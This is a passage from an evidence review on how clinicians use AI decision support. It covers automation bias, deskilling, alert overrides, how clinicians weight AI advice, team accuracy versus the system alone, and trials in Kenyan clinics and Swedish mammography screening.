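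A study of displaying the system's reliability had a more encouraging result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a traffic light with a numerical rating averaged from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

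That is a useful gain from a simple addition to the screen. But other models may detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, because models trained on similar texts can make the same mistakes. If all three raters shared ChatGPT's error, the physician would see a green light beside it and have even less reason to check. The remedy therefore needs a trial with errors that language models make on their own.

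Nobody has shown how much training helps. Wrong advice misled the Pakistani physicians even after 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, and physicians without the course might have done worse. In a Radiological Society of North America press release, Dratsch proposed teaching users how a system arrives at its advice and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. The mammography experiment didn't test either proposal.

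### Deskilling

Deskilling, the loss of skill through reliance on decision support, would also make errors harder to catch. The most discussed evidence for it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

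*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting software in late 2021. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others, and the study included only examinations done without it. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software's introduction, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

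This was an observational study, so something other than the software may have caused the decline. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex didn't remove the decline. Seasonal changes or differences in why patients were referred could still explain some of it, and the reason for referral was missing for more than a third of the examinations. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

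In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors may have reallocated their skills. If software reliably finds polyps, a doctor might pay less attention to spotting them and more to exposing the whole bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. This could be sensible when the software is running, but it doesn't help a patient whose colonoscopy is done without it. The letter therefore recommends regular practice with the software off. In their published reply, the Polish researchers said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

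Later work has been more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software. Among experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3% before the software and 27.2% after its removal. Among inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant.

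However, the study was too small to rule out a meaningful loss. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. It also tested a different question, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software by the final measurements, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Polish doctors may have got into the habit of waiting for the software to mark a polyp, and such a habit could fade once the software is gone. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when detection software was running. A temporary habit is less worrying than a lost skill, but it is still dangerous if the software fails.

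In another study, by Okumura and colleagues, detection without software didn't decline over three years, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls "a reassuring signal". But doctors often improve over such a long period anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. In a smaller study of only six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), those who had trained with detection software did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally.

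Even if the Polish decline is real, a centre may still have reason to use the software. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which software raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors gain 8.1 points with the software and lose 6 without it, a centre's overall detection rate rises when it uses the software in more than about 43% of examinations. But if the trials' control groups included doctors who had already lost some unaided skill, part of the 8.1 points only makes up for that loss.

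### From experiments to the ward

The error rates in these experiments don't transfer directly to practice. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, participants accepted wrong advice in about 26 of every 100 decisions, because more than half of the recommendations were wrong and they accepted half of those. If a system were wrong in 2% of cases and clinicians still accepted half of its errors, they would accept wrong advice in one of every 100 decisions.

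Clinicians might not accept the same share of errors in practice. They can examine the patient and ask a colleague, and they have more to lose if they are wrong, which should make them more careful. But they are also busier, and when errors are rare they have less reason to expect one. They could therefore accept more errors or fewer, and the share may well differ between a clinic and a night shift.

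The few results from ordinary care are mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians corrected most of the errors, which is better than the experiments might suggest. But they accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and about 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots. The paper also cites a study in which wrong alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall.

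Some failures are almost impossible to notice when treating one patient at a time. The Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis from health records, was already running in hundreds of American hospitals when outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. Sánchez reports that it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A physician might well have noticed the false alarms but had no way to count the cases the model missed.

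Whether clinicians catch an error therefore depends on the clinician and the error. An experienced physician who has seen the kidney results will probably reject nitrofurantoin. A trainee with forty orders to sign may not, and neither is likely to notice a missing alert for a drug that isn't in the record. A hospital that relies on clinicians' review to make a system safe needs to know how many errors its staff catch in their usual working conditions.

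Sánchez proposes studying how often clinicians disagree with a system and how well they perform without it as possible measures of safety. The disagreement rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret on its own. If clinicians reject 2% of recommendations, the system may be excellent, or the clinicians may have stopped reading its advice. To tell which, the hospital would have to sample cases in which clinicians accepted the recommendation and have someone who hasn't seen the system's advice decide those cases again.

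## Do clinicians ignore correct advice?

In two studies, clinicians overrode most of the alerts they saw when prescribing drugs. Karen Nanji and colleagues reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* in 2014 that clinicians in outpatient practices overrode 53% of about 157,000 medication alerts. In a second study, published in 2018, clinicians at a large teaching hospital overrode 73% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs.

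An override is only neglect if the alert deserved more weight, and many alerts don't. Reviewers judged 53% of the outpatient overrides appropriate, and about 60% of those in the hospital. If the outpatient figures apply to all the alerts, clinicians wrongly dismissed about one alert in four. The average hides a large difference between kinds of alert, though, as two kinds from the outpatient study show:

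| Subject of the alert | Share overridden | Share of those overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergies | 77% | 92% |
| Patient's kidney function | 78% | 12% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts about equally often, although they were usually right to dismiss the allergy alerts and usually wrong to dismiss the kidney alerts. By these figures, clinicians wrongly dismiss more than two-thirds of kidney alerts, such as a warning that nitrofurantoin is unsuitable for a patient with failing kidneys.

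Some of these overrides probably harm patients. Adrian Wong and colleagues studied about 2,400 overridden alerts in intensive care and reported in *BMJ Quality & Safety* in 2018 that reviewers judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Part of that difference arises because reviewers call an override inappropriate largely when it puts the patient at risk.

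### How false alarms affect true ones

When most alerts don't matter, dismissing them unread is usually the right decision and always the quickest. Outside researchers found that 88% of the alerts from Epic's sepsis model were false. A physician who dismissed all of them would be right 88% of the time, but she would also dismiss the alert for every patient whose sepsis the model had detected.

In a 2017 study in *BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making*, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that primary care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during the same visit. Acceptance fell further when more of the reminders were repeats. But clinicians didn't become less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time, which suggests that the number of alerts and their repetition matter more than any general weariness with computers. AI can cause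 similar trouble. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, Strong, Rogers and colleagues report that frequent false alarms gave clinicians more to review and disrupted their work.

One remedy is to interrupt clinicians only for important alerts. In a 2009 paper, Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. One sorted its alerts by severity, while the other showed them all the same way. Prescribers accepted 29% of the moderately severe alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. They also accepted all of the most severe alerts at the first, but only because the software required it.

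Forcing clinicians to comply with an alert can also be dangerous. Brian Strom and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians either to usual practice or to an alert that made it very hard to prescribe warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. According to their 2010 report in the *Archives of Internal Medicine*, clinicians gave up the order 57% of the time with the alert and 14% without it. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs, so some of the overrides it prevented would have been correct.

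### Radiologists and a more accurate AI

A drug alert gives the physician little indication of how likely it is to be right. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied a more informative kind of advice, an AI's estimate of the probability that a chest X-ray shows a particular abnormality. The study included 227 radiologists, most of them from companies that read images remotely for American hospitals and clinics, and 324 past patients from Stanford.

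The radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: with the image alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. For each abnormality, they used a slider to rate how likely it was and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Sixty-eight of them read the same X-rays with and without the AI, about half of them after a gap of at least two weeks, so the researchers could measure how much the AI changed their assessments. The researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

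The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its probabilities, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's on average, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%, which supports the claim that clinicians can use information the software lacks.

The radiologists had little obvious reason to distrust the AI. Before starting, they had seen its results in earlier tests and its output for 50 example patients. Afterwards, only 16% said it was inaccurate.

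### What underweighting does to a decision

A clinician reading an X-ray can underestimate the chance of disease by giving advice too little weight. Suppose that one in ten similar patients has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. The clinician sees something on the X-ray that doubles the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of 18%. Independent advice then multiplies the odds by nine, which makes them 18 to 9, a probability of 67%.

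Suppose the reader gives the advice half the weight it deserves. Weights apply to the logarithm of the odds, so half weight turns the factor of nine into its square root, three. Her odds are then 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. If she treats only patients she thinks are more likely than not to have pneumonia, she won't treat this one, although two in three such patients have it.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights that radiologists actually used. Their best-fitting model was roughly:

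log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading) + 0.26 × log(factor from the AI)

When the advice is independent, both weights should be 1. The radiologists gave their own reading nearly full weight and the AI about a quarter of full weight. In the pneumonia example, these weights produce a probability of about 32%.

Whether the difference changes the patient's care depends on how high the probability must be before the radiologist acts. The radiologists' recommendations implied that they typically considered a false alarm about half as bad as a missed abnormality. Someone with those preferences should act when the probability of an abnormality is above 33%, so she would treat at 40% but not at 32%.

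### Counting the same evidence twice

Underweighting alone can't explain why the AI failed to help. A radiologist who gives good advice too little weight still moves in the right direction, so she should do at least slightly better than without it. Judging by the model, radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose the AI's factor of nine comes mostly from the shadow, which the radiologist has already taken into account. The AI's reading should then raise her odds by a factor of only, say, 1.2, which makes the correct probability 21%. With the estimated weights she still reaches 32%, so she relies on the AI too much even though she gives it only a quarter of its apparent weight.

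Radiologists can even adjust their estimates in the wrong direction after seeing the AI's. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality and the AI estimates a 30% chance for one patient. A radiologist who already suspects the abnormality should perhaps become less suspicious, because the AI's estimate from the same image is only 30%, but may instead treat it as evidence of the abnormality because it is above 10%. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their own estimates, whereas the model of correct reasoning would have lowered them. They became more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but less accurate on the uncertain cases, which cancelled out that gain.

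The weights describe the radiologists as a group. Individuals differed considerably, and 48% did better with the AI than without it. The AI was also a research model from 2019 that gave only a number. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the findings apply to generative AI.

People also neglect advice that isn't given as a probability. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI made a qualitative recommendation and participants gave too much weight to their own first assessments. Reliance on AI was also low in a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists. Low reliance is neglect only if more reliance was warranted, so interpreting it requires knowing how accurate both the doctors and the software were.

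### Good suggestions left out of the plan

The randomised trial by Wu and colleagues suggests that physicians leave out much of the good advice a language model gives them, even though being able to question the advice and have the model explain it might make it harder to ignore.

The trial used the researchers' own NOHARM benchmark, which has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. The cases came from questions that primary care physicians at Stanford had sent to specialists, with details changed to protect patients. For each case, three physicians rated dozens of possible actions on a nine-point scale. An action rated seven or more belongs in the plan, and one rated three or less does not. An error is severe only if all three raters gave the action the most extreme rating. A plan's overall score is higher if it includes the needed actions and avoids harmful ones, and errors that could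 do more harm lower the score more.

The worst of the 28 recent AI models in the main comparison made at least one severe error in more than 22% of these cases. *Independent benchmark* (2026), an announcement from the medical information company AMBOSS, reports that the company's own product had the lowest rate, 2.9%, and the highest overall score, 86.15%. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

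For the trial, 101 American generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases. They did two with conventional resources and no AI, two with GPT-5.4 available in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked, including other AI products. The researchers varied the order so that practice wouldn't favour one condition.

Physicians scored significantly higher in both conditions that allowed AI. Some didn't use it even when they could, and those who did use it scored higher still. That last comparison is less reliable, because the physicians who chose to use the AI may have differed from the others in other ways.

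But the improvement was small compared with the gap between unaided physicians and the best models, so physicians with AI still scored below many systems working alone. Wu and colleagues reviewed the chats and found that the physicians had left many of GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions out of their plans. If the physicians had added every suggestion to their plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4 did in those chats.

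Physicians therefore contributed something the AI had missed. They made relatively fewer diagnostic errors than the models, but relatively more errors in counselling, such as failing to tell a patient which symptoms should bring her back. Most did not discuss the case with the AI at length. The median physician who used the chat sent one message per case, and sending more messages wasn't associated with a better score.

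It is harder to say how much of this was neglect. A physician may have read a suggestion and rejected it for a good reason, or thought some advice to the patient was too obvious to write down. The automated grader also often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. Its ratings agreed with physicians' about as closely as physicians agreed with one another, so they were probably reliable, but such strict grading can still make a sensible short plan look incomplete.

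The score may also make accepting all of an AI's advice look better than it is. The raters considered medical harm to the patient and ignored cost, so an unnecessary but harmless blood test would lose few or no points. A physician who ordered every test an AI mentioned would run a slower, more expensive clinic. The cases were written accounts of puzzling but mostly non-urgent outpatient problems, so the results may not apply to hospital patients or routine visits.

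Even so, the trial is good evidence that giving physicians a capable system doesn't ensure that patients benefit from its advice. The physicians left out some actions that the raters considered important, even though they had the suggestions on their screens while they wrote.

### When neglect is reasonable

A physician can give advice little weight and still be reasoning well, because she may not know how accurate it is. Suppose one system warns about 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it, so a warning multiplies the odds of pneumonia by nine. Another warns about half of each group, so its warnings don't change the odds. If she doesn't know which system she is using, it is reasonable for her to raise the odds by less than a factor of nine.

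If the physician thinks her hospital's system is equally likely to be good or useless, she should expect a warning for 70% of patients with pneumonia and 30% of those without, so a warning should multiply her odds of pneumonia by only 2.3. In the earlier example, this would raise her estimate to 34%, which is lower than the estimate of the reader who gave good advice half weight. If the system is in fact good, her patient is worse off because of her caution, but whoever bought the system without measuring its accuracy or without telling her the result is mainly at fault.

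This excuse doesn't fit the radiology experiment well, since those radiologists had seen the AI's results. It fits many hospitals better, because a published accuracy figure may come from patients unlike the hospital's own, and software can become less accurate when a laboratory changes its tests or a hospital changes how it keeps records.

Earlier false alarms are also a good reason for doubt if they concern the same kind of advice. If a system has wrongly flagged dozens of old rashes as allergies, a physician should discount its allergy alerts. She has learned much less about its kidney alerts, which may use a simple and reliable laboratory result. People also tend to judge software's mistakes harshly. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, people who had seen an algorithm make errors became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it do better than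 a human forecaster.

Fear of a lawsuit could make physicians neglect advice only when it is reassuring. If an AI says an abnormality is unlikely, a radiologist may hesitate to rule it out, because a missed cancer is easier to blame on her than an unnecessary scan. Agarwal and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea, in which radiologists report whichever probability is higher, their own or the AI's. It fitted the data worse than their main model, because radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that nothing was there. But the radiologists in the experiment were reading past cases and couldn't be sued over them, so fear of liability may have more influence in practice.

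A physician may also reject advice because she has information about the patient that the system lacks. An override count includes both these decisions and careless clicks, so the studies of alerts needed reviewers to tell them apart.

### Neglect and overreliance in the same clinician

The same clinician can easily rely too much on some of a system's advice and neglect other advice that is correct. Suppose a system is very accurate about drug interactions but poor at choosing doses. A clinician who trusts all its advice to the same moderate degree will reject too much of the advice on interactions and accept too much of the advice on doses. Clinicians override allergy and kidney alerts at similar rates, as we would expect if they react to alerts in general instead of judging each kind separately.

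The design of the screen can have the same effect. The easiest response to an alert that interrupts a prescription is to dismiss it, and the easiest response to an order form already filled in with the software's preferred drug is to sign it. A busy physician who takes the easiest option both times will neglect the alert and rely too much on the preselected drug, even though her opinion of the software hasn't changed.

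In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. The 16% may be too high, because the researchers counted 50 unrecorded responses as rejections, and some participants had only 45 seconds for each case. If all 50 were responses to correct advice, participants actively rejected only 9% of the correct recommendations.

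Even the lower figure would matter with an accurate system. Suppose a system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and clinicians still accept half of its wrong recommendations and reject 9% of its correct ones. They would follow 25 wrong recommendations and reject about 86 correct ones. Many of those 86 patients might still get good care, because the clinician may choose another treatment that works, but a single wrong recommendation could kill someone. A hospital therefore needs to know what happened to both groups of patients before it urges staff to trust the system more or trust it less.

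## When do a clinician and a system together do better than either alone?

Clinicians correct some of a system's errors and reject some of its good advice, so their review can raise accuracy or lower it. A short calculation shows when it does which. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *c* the chance that the final decision is right when the advice is right, and *w* the chance that it is right when the advice is wrong. Then:

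team accuracy = *a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

A system deciding alone would have accuracy *a*. Subtracting *a* × *c* from both sides shows that the team does better than that only if:

(1 − *a*) × *w* > *a* × (1 − *c*)

The left side is the share of all cases in which the clinician corrects an error by the system, and the right side is the share in which the clinician makes a wrong decision despite correct advice.

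Suppose the system is 90% accurate and the clinician corrects 40% of its errors (*w* = 0.40). In 1,000 cases the system makes 100 errors, and she corrects 40 of them. Together they do better than the system alone only if she wrongly changes fewer than 40 of its 900 correct recommendations, which means preserving more than 95.6% of them. If the system is 98% accurate, it makes 20 errors and she corrects eight. She must then preserve more than 99.2% of the 980 correct recommendations, wrongly changing fewer than eight.

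A better system therefore makes case-by-case review harder to justify on accuracy alone, because clinicians have fewer errors to catch and more correct advice that they could override by mistake. They may also catch a smaller share of the errors, since these are likely to be subtler and nobody expects them. If *w* fell to 0.20 at 98% accuracy, the clinician would have to preserve 99.6% of the correct advice just to match the system's accuracy. At the rates that Dratsch and colleagues found for very experienced radiologists reading mammograms, review would improve accuracy only if the system were less than about 72% accurate.

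A team can do worse than the system alone and still do much better than the clinician alone. Suppose a clinician is 80% accurate alone and a system is 90% accurate. If she keeps 93% of the system's correct advice and corrects 40% of its errors, the team is 87.7% accurate, which is 7.7 points better than the clinician alone but 2.3 points worse than the system alone.

### What the formula leaves out

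The formula counts every mistake equally. If the benefit of correcting an error is five times the harm of overriding a correct recommendation, the clinician working with the 98% accurate system needs to keep only 95.9% of its correct recommendations.

The system's accuracy is also measured on particular patients and may differ on others. If a system that scored 98% in testing is only 80% accurate at a new hospital, the clinician has to keep just 90% of its correct advice for her review to improve accuracy. Review can be worth having as protection against cases the system was never tested on, even if it slightly lowers accuracy on familiar ones. A hospital could get some of that protection with less loss of accuracy by first testing the system on its own patients.

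Shared blind spots reduce *w*. If the clinician and the software both rely on the same incomplete medication list, they will miss the same interaction, so *w* is close to zero for that kind of error. This can go unnoticed in an experiment with planted errors, because researchers tend to plant errors that a clinician could in principle detect.

### Seven clinical studies

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version of the condition and apply their theory to seven studies. In each study, clinicians gave their own answer, saw the system's and then made a final decision. The published counts of right and wrong decisions give these rates:

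| Task | System's accuracy (*a*) | Right despite wrong advice (*w*) | Right with correct advice (*c*) | *c* needed to beat the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 80% | 66% | 80% | 84% |
| Electrocardiograms | 70% | 29% | 83% | 88% |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 86% | 89% | 75% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 83% | 49% | 84% | 90% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 81% | 39% | 90% | 91% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 80% | 63% | 90% | 84% |
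| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 73% | 42% | 95% | 84% |

Clinicians using the system did better than clinicians alone in all seven studies, but they did better than the system alone in only three (spinal X-rays, ulcerative colitis and colorectal lesions). The inflammation study came very close. In 4,480 decisions, clinicians were right 339 times when the advice was wrong, and wrong 360 times when the advice was right.

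In the four failures the system was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong system discourages clinicians from correcting it. Their counts better fit the explanation that the knee radiologists lost the advantage mainly through automation neglect, which means ignoring the system when it was right. When the radiologists had been right at first and the system was wrong, they kept their answer in 202 of 223 cases, so they were hardly discouraged. But they also kept their answer in 238 of the 284 cases where they had been wrong and the system was right.

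The seven studies are a weak guide to current systems. Five used simulated advice, the X-ray study had only seven orthopaedists and 12 images, and no system was more than 84% accurate. But they show that a clinician and a system together can do better than either alone. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof by Peng and others that this is generally impossible for anyone who knows only the overall accuracy of each. The clinician has to know something about the particular case to decide whether to trust the system's advice or her own judgement.

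### When both have seen the same evidence

Where that knowledge might come from is the subject of a mathematical model by Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They distinguish four outcomes:

- **Augmentation.** The clinician does better with the system than without it.
- **Impairment.** She does worse with it.
- **Automation.** The system does best alone.
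- **Complementarity.** The clinician with the system does better than either alone.

Augmentation and automation can both hold at once, as in the example of the 87.7% accurate team.

In the model, the effect of advice is the value of the new information in it minus the loss from using the advice badly. A system can be very accurate and still give an expert almost no new information. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The clinician and the system each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two flags based on separate evidence raise it to 83%.

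But if the system always flags the patients the clinician flags, because both flags are based on the same shadow on an X-ray, the second flag adds no information and the probability stays at 6.5%. The radiologists in Agarwal's study appeared to count such shared evidence twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

The full model has the clinician and the system each estimate an unknown quantity from a set of clues. Let λ be the share of the system's clues that the clinician already has. Precision, the inverse of the variance, measures how much information someone has. Write *p* for the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, *h* for that of the clinician's clues and *s* for that of the system's, with *T* as the sum of all three. The expected squared errors are:

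- clinician alone: 1/(*p* + *h*)
- system alone: 1/(*p* + *s*)
- clinician with the system, ignoring the overlap: 1/*T* + 2λ*s*/*T*²

The term 1/*T* is the error she would have if the clues really were separate, and the other term is the penalty for overlap. If *p* and *h* are both 1 and she already has two-thirds of the system's clues, the result depends on how much the system knows:

| System's precision (*s*) | Clinician alone | System alone | Clinician with system | Best choice |
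|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.51 | Clinician alone |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | Both together |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | System alone |

The weak system makes the clinician's decisions worse, because its advice mostly repeats what she already knows and she counts that information twice. With the middling system, the two together do better than either alone. The strong system also improves her decisions, but she would do better to leave them to the system.

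When the overlap is below one-half, even a weak system helps. Above an upper limit (three-quarters in this example), the pair is never the best choice. The clinician should decide alone until the system has more information than she does, and the system should decide alone after that. A clinician who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse with the system's advice than without it, or worse than the system alone.

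Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually wins if systems improve and people don't get better at using them. This holds only if the system has access to enough of the clues, and it won't know about a patient's wince or her habit of halving her tablets unless somebody records it. Their model also assumes that clinicians give the advice the full weight it appears to deserve, whereas Agarwal's radiologists gave it about a quarter of that. Nobody has yet measured λ in a clinic, so we can't use the model to tell which tasks fall on which side of the limits.

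Its practical suggestion is still good. Developers could train systems to predict what clinicians miss, and a screen could separate new information from what they already know. "Kidney function has fallen since your last visit" is more useful to a physician than a second opinion on the results in front of her.

### What experiments show on average

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in medicine and many other fields, in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They measured differences in standard deviations to combine tasks scored in different ways. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts, the result depended on which was stronger. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but did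 worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

Most of those experiments used older, non-generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers and extract the results. By 26 October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People and AI together beat people alone by 0.53 but trailed the better of people or AI alone by 0.35. More capable AI has therefore not solved the problem, as the team-accuracy condition would predict.

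The comparison between the team and the better of its two members working alone comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Leaving out the outliers shrinks the team's deficit to 0.20. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the team, because the higher of two noisy scores is probably inflated by chance. The agents may have made mistakes that the small human checks missed, although a second AI model found no wrong numbers in a sample of 30 papers.

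The average hides large differences between experiments. Teams did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, which fits the proposals for dividing cases in radiology. Compared with working alone, people also improved more when the AI explained its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as ideas to test in new experiments, because the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. A hospital can't predict its own result from an average over essays, computer code and diagnoses. It can conclude from the two analyses that "better than the clinician alone" is a low bar, and that it should also test the system alone.

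### A safety check in Kenyan clinics

Almost all of this evidence comes from experiments on past or invented cases, but Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested an assistive system in ordinary patient care. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. They see everything from fevers to chest pain, often with no senior colleague to ask.

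The system, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check the record each time the officer finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell means there is advice she can choose to read. A red alert interrupts her until she acknowledges it, but she doesn't have to change her decision. This partly avoids the anchoring problem, because the officer commits to a plan before she sees the advice.

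*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda, which had randomly given about half of its officers access to the system. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit came from then rated a sample of the records. In the main study period, officers with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That is one fewer visit with a diagnostic error in every 18, and one fewer with a treatment error in every 14.

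The system worked well only after Penda fixed its faults and encouraged staff to use it. In the first month, officers left red alerts unresolved almost as often as the control group, for whom the software ran silently. Penda then fixed technical faults, appointed a champion in each clinic and showed officers how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits ending with a red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the control group. Officers also began to trigger fewer red alerts in the first place, which suggests that they were learning from the system and not losing skill. However, visits took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

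Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the control group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Judging by the published figures, the physicians found treatment errors in roughly half of all visits, yet nearly everyone who answered had improved. Most primary care patients with a cough recover whether or not the prescription was ideal, so even a large fall in errors may hardly change how people feel a week later.

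The ratings may also overstate the system's benefit. The physicians judged written records, and AI Consult led officers to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may reflect the notes rather than the care. Pairs of physicians agreed only fairly well about what counted as an error. OpenAI paid for the study, and its employees helped to analyse it.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later ran a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics, published as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the system. The main outcome was a measure of health: treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

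Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the system, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The true effect probably lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so the results make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a small one. Detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients.

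Expert reviewers again preferred the records from the AI group. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. Like the first study, the trial found better decisions in the records but did not demonstrate a gain in health.

Officers often did not fully follow the system's advice, which may explain part of the gap. The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72% of cases. This time the researchers added no incentives to use the system, so the trial shows better than the first study what happens when a clinic simply switches it on.

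For assistive use, the two studies support a background check that gives feedback after the clinician has made a plan and costs about four cents a patient. They found no sign that it harmed anyone, though neither was large enough to rule out rare harms. But they can't show whether an officer with the system does better than the system alone, because the system never treated anyone and only commented on what an officer had already asked, examined and written down.

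### Mammograms in Sweden

The randomised MASAI trial in Sweden is the best evidence that clinicians assisted by AI can find more disease with less work. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the trial had 53,043 women in the group with AI and 52,872 in the group without.

In the AI group, only mammograms with the highest risk score (10 out of 10) went to a second radiologist, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious areas on the image. Radiologists decided which women to recall, so from the patient's perspective the software played an assistive role. However, its risk score largely determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, without a clinician's judgement.

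*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group. They did so without recalling many more healthy women. Sánchez notes that the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups in an interim analysis of 80,033 participants.

Finding more cancers is not the same as helping more women, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which appear after a normal screening result and before the next screening. They tend to be more aggressive, and they include the cancers that radiologists missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results:

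| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
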